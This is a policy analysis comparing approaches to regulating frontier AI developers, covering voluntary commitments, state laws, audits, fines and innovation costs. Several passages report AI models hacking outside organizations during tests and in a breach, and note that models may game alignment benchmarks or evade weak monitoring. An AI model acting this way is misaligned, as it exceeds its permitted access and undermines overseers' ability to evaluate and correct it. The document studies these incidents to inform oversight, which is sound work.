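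Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the commitment's four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking. Employees responsible for oversight need enough authority to make the controls work. Outside auditors would assess the company, and an independent board committee would review progress reports.

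These duties mostly concern how a company operates, whichever model it is developing. They resemble the management-based rules for meat plants, except that no government inspector checks the results. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the commitment as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

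The original agreement had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to convene the independent board committee by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording.

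The companies have until December 31 to hire auditors, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract before its auditor had seen any records. A separate problem is whether the auditors can do this work at all.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment. Microsoft is taking part in the secret review of models, so the government may still examine Microsoft's models before release. Amazon found the flaw in Fable and supplies computing power to Anthropic, but the commitment gives it no safety duties of its own. The six companies that signed include no Chinese developers of frontier models.

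Under the announced terms, a signatory that misses a deadline would not be fined or lose permission to release models. It would probably face bad publicity and pressure from the White House. But California could fine a large developer for failing to follow its new control standards if the developer had included them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's June commitments also carried a more direct threat, because Lutnick expressly linked them to restoring the licence requirement.

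### Comparing the two cases

| | Restrictions on particular models | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Anthropic shut its models down within hours | Companies took 65 days to agree on deadlines, and the last one falls 124 days after signing |
| Legal certainty | Disputed export-control powers for Anthropic, and only a request to OpenAI | Clearly voluntary |
| Openness | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework | Public commitments and deadlines |
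| Internal deployment | The export controls covered Anthropic's foreign employees, while OpenAI's limits concerned release | Controls and monitoring could cover internal models |
| Power to stop something | Officials could make Anthropic suspend access | Officials gained no new power |

The government acted quickly against Fable, but it had few options between leaving the model available and making it unavailable worldwide. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials need a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies. Anthropic eventually satisfied the government partly by blocking one type of request. If Sacks is right, officials had asked for a fix before the shutdown. Even so, an order to block those requests by a deadline, with an outside test of the new filter, might have addressed the danger without cutting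 off most users.

The Joint Commitment could do more than a release restriction to address the risks of internal deployment. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had internet access by mistake, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. As with the Hugging Face breach, better controls on testing might have prevented this, but delaying release would not have.

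The export controls covered some internal use, but the rules depended on an employee's nationality. A foreign researcher needed a licence to study Fable's safeguards, while an American colleague could have used the same model for a risky experiment. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block a dangerous model might later prohibit activities inside companies, such as fully automated AI development. Officials would need a different legal basis for such a prohibition.

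The Joint Commitment leaves the decision to stop a dangerous project with the company. An auditor might warn the board, and the board could suspend the work, but the executives and directors would still weigh the danger against a possible commercial loss. The June actions gave the decision to officials, who could act without explaining their reasons. The FRONTIER Act would combine internal controls with a government power to intervene.

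These two cases are weak evidence about how such a statute would work. The companies signed the Joint Commitment only three months after the Anthropic shutdown, so their cooperation may have depended on that earlier use of force. Anthropic and OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, which gave them an unusually strong reason to avoid a long fight with the government.

Anthropic's relationship with the administration was also unusual. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Hostility toward Anthropic may have affected the government's decision, although Amazon's finding gave the government a separate reason to act. Another administration, or a country with independent regulators,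 might have handled the same evidence differently.

Nobody has shown that taking Fable offline prevented an attack, or that leaving it online would have caused one. The Joint Commitment's deadlines had not arrived by early December, so no audits under it had been completed. Even if every company meets the deadlines, the first results will mostly show whether companies hired people and wrote standards. It would take much longer to learn whether those standards reduced dangerous incidents.

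## Which approach is easier to enforce?

When a law regulates developers, officials can fairly easily tell which companies it covers, because companies keep records of what they spend. Checking compliance is harder. Officials can quickly see whether a company has published a safety framework, but they need expertise and inside access to judge whether the framework is any good. Rules about a model's capabilities give officials something more definite to look for, if someone has run a demanding test.

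### What officials would have to check

| What the law depends on | What officials would examine | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip records, electricity use and the developer's calculations | Cheap, once the law says which operations count |
| Spending or revenue | Accounts, invoices and payroll | Cheap, except for costs that AI shares with other work |
| An evaluation result | The model, the test and how hard the testers tried | Expensive, and a low score needs expert interpretation |
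| Compliance with a safety framework | Test records, approvals and interviews with staff | Moderate if the promises are specific, hard if they are vague |
| Quality of a safety framework | The company's whole argument that its precautions are enough | Mostly a matter of judgement |

Accountants could check a company's spending without knowing anything about biological weapons. They could also check some of the promises in a company's framework. If a company says that two employees must approve every download of a model's weights, an accountant can compare the download log with the approvals in an afternoon. It is much harder to judge whether two approvals would stop a spy, because that depends on who the employees are and what else the spy could try.

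In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bases its proposed federal law on this difference. It distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy, since those judgements would shape the next set of standards.

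ARI also wants officials to test models and inspect companies, because each finds failures the other misses. Officials might learn from a test that a model had crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, or from an inspection that the developer never ran the tests it had promised.

For AI used internally, ARI would have companies report the share of their compute that goes to systems working autonomously on research. An auditor can check that figure against the cluster's records. A company's estimate of how many hours of human work those systems replaced is much easier to dispute, so ARI would treat it only as a supplement.

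In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that auditors have enough to audit, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders could prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned to game the test during training. A licensing office would have the same problem when reviewing a developer's safety case.

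### California's first year

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. California trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies some power to verify what developers say. The system for verification is less developed than the system for disclosure. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

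In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found the omission and alleged at least three violations of the law.

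OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says this framework doesn't assess loss of control. Anyone can confirm the tiers are missing by comparing OpenAI's documents. Finding out whether OpenAI had assigned tiers privately would require access to the company, and a court might have to decide whether the law required it to publish them.

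The allegation is possible only because OpenAI made a specific promise. A company that had promised to "consider relevant risks" would have been much harder to accuse. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects, but it mainly punishes broken promises, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it.

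The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records that SB 53 doesn't require it to publish, but Bonta issued this one after the harm had happened and become public.

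### Promises that companies rewrite

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each walked back or worked around their safety commitments over the past two years. The paper doesn't list the cases, but the companies' own documents mostly support the claim.

Anthropic's changes are the clearest. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Its policy had also committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, with some room to relax the safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological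 and chemical weapons. A changed threshold isn't necessarily weaker, so these later changes are poorer evidence for ARI's claim.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the rival. The clause lets OpenAI avoid a commitment, which is less serious than breaking one. The missing risk tiers look more like a workaround.

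The case against Google is weaker because it eventually published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new model it released. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Even if it was, the public could use the model during those three weeks.

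Some revisions are reasonable, since companies wrote their early policies before they had much experience with dangerous models. Outsiders know about Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes because the companies published them. But a commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive gives the public little protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from lowering their standards. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore recommends letting federal agencies set and enforce standards, and ARI's later blueprint would prohibit making those standards less protective from one cycle to the next.

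To enforce a minimum standard, officials would need a way to grade frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found that they fell short. The choice of weights can change which framework ranks higher. Suppose one framework scores 90 for testing and 30 for governance, and another scores 50 and 80. If testing counts for 70 percent, the first framework scores higher, 72 to 59. If it counts for 30 percent, the second scores higher, 71 to 48. Officials could defend either weighting, and a company that failed would challenge the one they chose.

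### What METR could and could not establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions.

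METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

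A regulator could learn a good deal from such a review. It shows that the public report was not enough to judge the monitoring, and that the reassuring conclusion might not apply to a more capable model. But people who read only a company's report can't tell whether it left something out, even though they can test its reasoning.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had written that threshold itself, yet even outside experts with its private data couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed it. If a legal duty had depended on the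 threshold, the regulator and Anthropic would each have had grounds to argue in court over whether the duty applied.

Readers can't easily check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other AI developers move faster. A government examiner could see such evidence without publishing it. But access to the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled every question, since much of it could plausibly be read in several ways and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

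Outside review has changed what Anthropic reports. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

It has also helped uncover a security incident. After the July disclosures about models that had broken into outside organizations, Anthropic was gathering more records for METR when it found some that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. These records revealed a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

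Anthropic had missed other problems too, including an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The company disclosed the gap in its August report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blogger at rud.is. An honest company can therefore give a regulator wrong information because it doesn't know what its own systems are doing.

### Who should do the checking?

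Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified information. Their main conflict of interest is political. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so an administration could pressure evaluators to be lenient with a friendly company or harsh with one it disliked. ARI would limit this pressure by writing the grounds for intervention into the statute. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI would also rotate evaluators and restrict moves between the government and the industry, to stop evaluators from growing too close to a company.

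Private verifiers could add capacity faster, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* rates them and testing by CAISI as the two strongest ways to vet models. But verifiers might be lenient to win business, so ARI would send their fees through a regulator-run fund and cap how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer.

The cap would be hard to apply while the market was small. If only three developers needed verifiers and each paid the same amount, a verifier that worked for all three would get 33 percent of its revenue from each, so a 25 percent cap would exclude every verifier with no other business. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

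ARI would also make lenient verifiers easier to detect. At first, government examiners would do all the assessments. Later, a developer would choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assess the same risks. If enough good verifiers appeared, the government would assign a second one instead of assessing everything itself. A marked difference between the two assessments would lead to a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

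California has begun with a weaker version that doesn't require developers to have audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The state must set its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider a voluntary audit, but the audit won't settle whether the developer is liable. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies.

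The industry could instead pay for its own regulator, as American stockbrokers do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Google and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have proposed something similar for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another version. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a body might work.

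Every American frontier developer would have to join the body. Its staff would inspect how members chose data, trained models and monitored them after release, and models would have to pass safety tests even if a company planned to use them only internally. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle it. If that failed, the body's adjudicators would rule, and the developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

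The danger is that companies would write rules to suit themselves or to keep out competitors. Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats on the board than industry governors. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. New independent governors would need support from both groups, so that companies respected them but couldn't choose them alone. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own.

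Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals inspected, since each rule costs some of them more than others. That would help when one company cheats, but less so if every member wanted the same lenient rule, because the independent governors and the supervising agency would then have to resist all of them. ARI rejects the model for this reason and would give private verifiers no power to make rules.

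### Staff and money

CAISI has been small relative to the work that Congress might give it. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so that budget would have paid for ten engineers and no computing power. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and a reported initial budget of €46.5 million, but many of its staff worked on matters other than enforcement, such as research policy. By comparison, FINRA employs roughly 4,000 people to oversee a little over 3,000 brokerage firms.

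An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise but much more material to read at each one. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. Officials would need AI models to do most of the reading. They would also have to make sure those models weren't missing the behaviour they were looking for, which would be harder if they used the developer's own model.

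To pay for the staff, Thomas would charge companies that provide computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of half a percent on $20 billion of computing would raise $100 million a year, enough to hire a hundred engineers at his estimated cost of $1 million each. Congress could fund a government office in the same way, although Thomas points out that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

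An understaffed regulator that supervises developers could focus on the most worrying company and leave the others until later without delaying releases, which an understaffed licensing office could not do. That makes a developer-based law easier to run on a small budget, but it also makes neglect harder to notice.

### How much a fine would hurt

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. Developers in its top tier have spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. The fine would therefore come to

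$365 million ÷ $3.33 billion ≈ 11 percent

of the smallest such company's yearly AI spending. That is enough to get a board's attention, but few violations would last a year. A week's violation would cost at most $7 million, or about 0.2 percent.

The deterrent is even weaker if the company might not be caught. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in five chance that officials will notice if it skips a required test for 30 days. The expected fine is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than three hours. Doubling the chance of detection would deter the company as much as doubling the fine, and inspectors would also find problems that the company didn't know about.

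How a law counts violations can matter more than the fine for each one. OpenAI released three models without publishing tiers in four risk categories. If a court found that this broke SB 53, it might count three violations, one for each release, or twelve, one for each missing tier. The maximum penalty would be $3 million or $12 million. Under a rule that charged $1 million per violation per day, a 90-day delay would cost up to $270 million for three violations or $1.08 billion for twelve.

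Large fines can also discourage a company from writing down what went wrong. ARI would penalize developers that knowingly lied in their reports on automated research or failed to keep the required records, but not those that found and corrected their own mistakes in good faith. Under that rule, a company that discovered it had missed an incident, as Anthropic did, would be safer reporting it than hiding it.

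## What does each approach cost in innovation and competition?

Even developers that follow the rules spend staff time on compliance and wait for approvals, and they may drop projects that look too hard to get past the regulator. The rules also deter some would-be competitors from starting. Licensing and company-wide rules both have these effects, but in different proportions.

| Cost | Where it is heaviest | Who feels it most |
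|---|---|---|
| Compliance work | Company-wide frameworks, audits and verifiers | Mid-sized developers, because much of the work is the same at any size |
| Delay | A licence to release | Start-ups living on investors' money, and leaders whose advantage lasts only months |
| Deterred entry | A licence to operate, or a low threshold of any kind | New laboratories |
| Experiments never tried | A licence to train, or a cap on research compute | Laboratories with unusual ideas |

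### Compliance work

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that developers report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations. It estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, none of them small. That would be 333 hours per company if all 15 reported, according to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the department that its total was far too low.

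*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) has higher figures for a more demanding law, the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act. Its author, Rinehart, estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000. He opposed the bill and got the numbers by asking chatbots to read it, so they are very rough.

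The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of testing, documentation and quality management for a single model. Compliance would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or 1.34 percent of the investment in it, and about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or 0.07 percent. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its estimates were for a draft that differs from the final Act.

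It also counted the full price of a developer's chips as an investment in one model, although the developer can reuse them. If the developer used the chips for four similar projects, the shares would rise to about 1.8 percent and 0.26 percent. Both would still be small, but the share for the less expensive model would be nearly seven times as large.

Training costs have also risen since that estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Training programmes for frontier models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Rinehart's highest figure would be about 0.1 percent of a $500 million programme.

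*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an often-cited estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate is for systems such as hiring tools, which may be cheap to build. For a $500 million frontier model, 17 percent would be $85 million, far more than any of the estimates for frontier rules.

None of these figures covers the outside reviewers that the FRONTIER Act would require. Suppose a verifier assigns 20 reviewers to one company at $1 million each a year. The $20 million cost would be about 0.6 percent of the yearly AI spending of the smallest company in the Act's top tier. A company that had just entered the middle tier might need five reviewers, who would cost $5 million, or 1.5 percent of its spending.

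The staff time that compliance takes may matter more than the money. Epoch AI found that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. If the few researchers who understand a model best have to spend a month answering an auditor's questions, their other work stops, and the company can't easily hire replacements.

Regulators can reduce testing costs by running the cheapest tests first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The simplest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the sections of code that contain the flaws. If the model still fails clearly, it is unlikely to succeed against real software, and the regulator may not need further tests. If it passes, evaluators can move on to BountyBench, which more closely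 resembles a security expert's work, and then to CyberGym, which has many more flaws and appears to cost the most to run.

Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work at the European AI Office, would also weigh the burden against the company's size. The leading developers would pay for the most expensive tests anyway, because their models pass the easy ones.

### What a 30-day delay costs

A release licence makes users wait even for a model that passes. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a regulator holds every new model for 30 days while its developer keeps working, users will be behind by about

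14 × 30/365 ≈ 1.2 points

and the gap won't grow, since every model arrives the same 30 days late.

The gap would grow if development had to stop during each hold. With four holds a year, the developer would work for 245 days instead of 365, and the best score would rise by about 9.4 points instead of 14. Users would be 4.6 points behind after one year and 9.2 after two. A government that wants safety checks without losing much progress should therefore let research on the next model continue during holds, unless that research is itself the danger.

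The 1.2-point figure measures only test performance, and a point may be worth far more to a team looking for flaws in a hospital's software than to someone drafting emails. It excludes the developer's lost sales, what the developer would have learned from its customers during the month, and any harm that the check prevents. If the regulator delays only one company's model, users can switch to a rival, so they lose less and the company loses more.

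The evidence on approval delays is better in medicine. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk medical device of its kind with those for later devices of the same kind. The first devices took 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months. Stern calculated that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be first with a new kind of device.

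The novelty of the technology explained little of the extra time. Approval was considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests much of the delay came from officials and companies working out what evidence was needed. An AI regulator could avoid some of this delay by publishing its requirements before it receives the first application. Companies expect clear standards to save money too. In a survey of businesses that had signed the EU's voluntary AI Pact, a fifth thought complying with the rules for high-risk systems would cost at least 80 percent more without agreed technical standards.

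The comparison with devices has limits. Many devices need trials in patients, and a company can sell an approved design for years. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so an extra 7.2 months would do much more damage, leaving users about 8.4 points behind on Epoch AI's index. All the devices in Stern's study also needed approval, so we can't use it to estimate how many more companies would have invented without the requirement.

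### Experiments never tried

Like OpenAI, smaller developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that those runs took 12 percent of the research compute budget at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. A cap on a company's total research compute would therefore mainly limit experiments, and the company would probably give up its least certain ideas first.

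A release licence can also discourage experiments, because a developer decides what to try with the approval process in mind. Suppose it would cost $100 million to test a new type of model that has a 20 percent chance of earning $600 million. The expected profit is

0.2 × $600 million − $100 million = $20 million

and the test is worth running. If a long wait for approval reduced the earnings to $450 million, the expected result would be a $10 million loss. The developer would do better to make a model like those the regulator had already approved, even if the new type would have been safer.

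Company-wide rules interfere less with individual projects, because most projects can go ahead without anyone's permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would require companies to disclose major decisions. A cautious legal department might discourage some of those decisions, but researchers could still go ahead. This difference can't be measured directly, because nobody can count the experiments that never took place.

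### Does licensing protect incumbents?

The usual argument is that regulation favors large companies because they can afford lawyers and new companies can't. Some of the best evidence comes from the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

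The law also moved business towards large suppliers, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology services, such as advertising and visitor tracking, that more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these services for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

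These results are a good reason to exempt small companies from AI rules, but they are weaker evidence about frontier developers. A few thousand euros of legal work may be enough to stop an individual from making an app at home, but a new company that has raised $1 billion to train a frontier model won't give up because of a $1 million compliance bill.

Waiting is a more serious obstacle for that company. If it spends $20 million a month and has nothing to sell until a regulator approves its first model, a three-month review costs it $60 million. An established competitor can keep selling its previous model during its own review. So licensing probably protects incumbents, but mainly because they still have revenue while they wait.

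Congress could reduce this advantage with firm deadlines and lower fees. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a major drug application but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

Licensing could also hurt the leading companies. If only the most capable models need approval, a competitor slightly behind can sell its model immediately. Denain and Wu explain that this competitor may also spend less on research, because it can copy what has already worked for the leaders. The restrictions of June 2026 applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest developers, and gave other developers time to catch up.

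Most AI start-ups would not need a licence under any of the main proposals, because they use other companies' models. New York's law explicitly exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These start-ups would still have to wait for new models along with everyone else.

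Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold for regulation spares small companies and reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. Recent accounts support the first claim. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Both companies had trained capable models, yet their spending was probably well below $1 billion a year even with salaries included. There is less evidence for the second claim because no country has used such a threshold for long enough to show whether more companies enter the market.

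The definition of spending would matter more with a lower spending trigger. New York's original RAISE Act covered companies that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MiniMax would exceed a $100 million limit if all its research compute counted, but its total would be about $32 million if only its final training runs did.

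### Growing past a threshold

A company may also decide to stay small. French companies face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below that threshold. Companies of that size also increased their innovation less than others when demand for their products grew. The economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent, although the loss was in minor improvements, not radical inventions.

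Frontier developers grow so fast that a revenue threshold would probably affect them less than it would affect slower-growing companies. A company with $495 million in revenue that expects to grow by 20 percent next year would have to give up about $94 million in sales to stay below SB 53's $500 million threshold for "large" developers. Few companies would do that to avoid a cost of, say, $5 million a year.

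Training compute is easier to adjust. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid the American threshold by making the run 6 percent smaller, with hardly any loss of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulators would then have reason to audit developers' training methods, which would take up time for both regulators and developers without making anyone safer.

Threshold effects are a bigger problem for companies that make ordinary AI products. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, points out that companies that have just outgrown the EU's small-business category have the same trouble raising money and complying with the rules as small businesses do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving these companies some of the relief that smaller ones receive. Eunews (2025) reported that this, together with further help for small businesses, would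 save at least €225 million a year.

Frontier laws can soften the effect by adding duties gradually. The FRONTIER Act does this with three tiers, but the requirement to hire a verifier still applies in full once a company reaches the top tier. A law could instead increase the number of audits, or the size of the audit team, as the company's spending rises.

As more companies reach a fixed compute threshold, it also imposes costs on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Maldonado calls this cost a "compliance tax" in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so the tax will spread if the threshold stays where it is.

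### What regulation might add

Regulation can also help innovation. Hospitals and banks may hesitate to use a powerful model if they can't judge its safety, and each would waste money by testing it separately. A credible public evaluation would let them share the result, much as doctors rely on the FDA instead of running their own drug trials. This works only if the evaluation is good, because a certificate from a lenient verifier might encourage people to use a model they should have avoided.

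Accidents can cost an industry more than the checks that would have prevented them. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the aircraft for twenty months, and Boeing's direct costs were about $20 billion. A serious AI accident could similarly lead a government to withdraw a whole group of models, including safe ones from careful companies, so those companies benefit from rules that restrain careless rivals.

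Companies that operate in several places would also save money if the rules matched. CSIS notes that deadlines for reporting incidents already differ between New York, California and the EU. Definitions can differ too. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of two states that use the same compute threshold but count operations differently, so a model is covered in only one.

A federal law would simplify compliance only if it replaced the state laws, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave the stronger ones in place. Maldonado suggests that CAISI develop a common, capability-based definition of frontier models and update it regularly.

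### Slower progress as a benefit

All these calculations treat slower progress as a loss. People who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, including many who signed "Pacing the Frontier", see value in being able to slow it down. In their view, a month's delay gives researchers time to study a model and companies time to fix the flaws it could exploit. A large enough catastrophe would also be permanent, unlike the loss of a month's benefits.

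Suppose a month's delay costs the public $20 billion, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2 percentage points

If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify the cost of delay. Nobody can reliably estimate such small changes, so people who agree about the cost of delay can still disagree about whether to accept it.

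If nobody uses a month's delay to test the model or improve defences, the delay only postpones the danger. Delay can also increase some risks, for instance by keeping a model that finds software flaws away from the people who would fix them, or by letting a less careful competitor take the lead.

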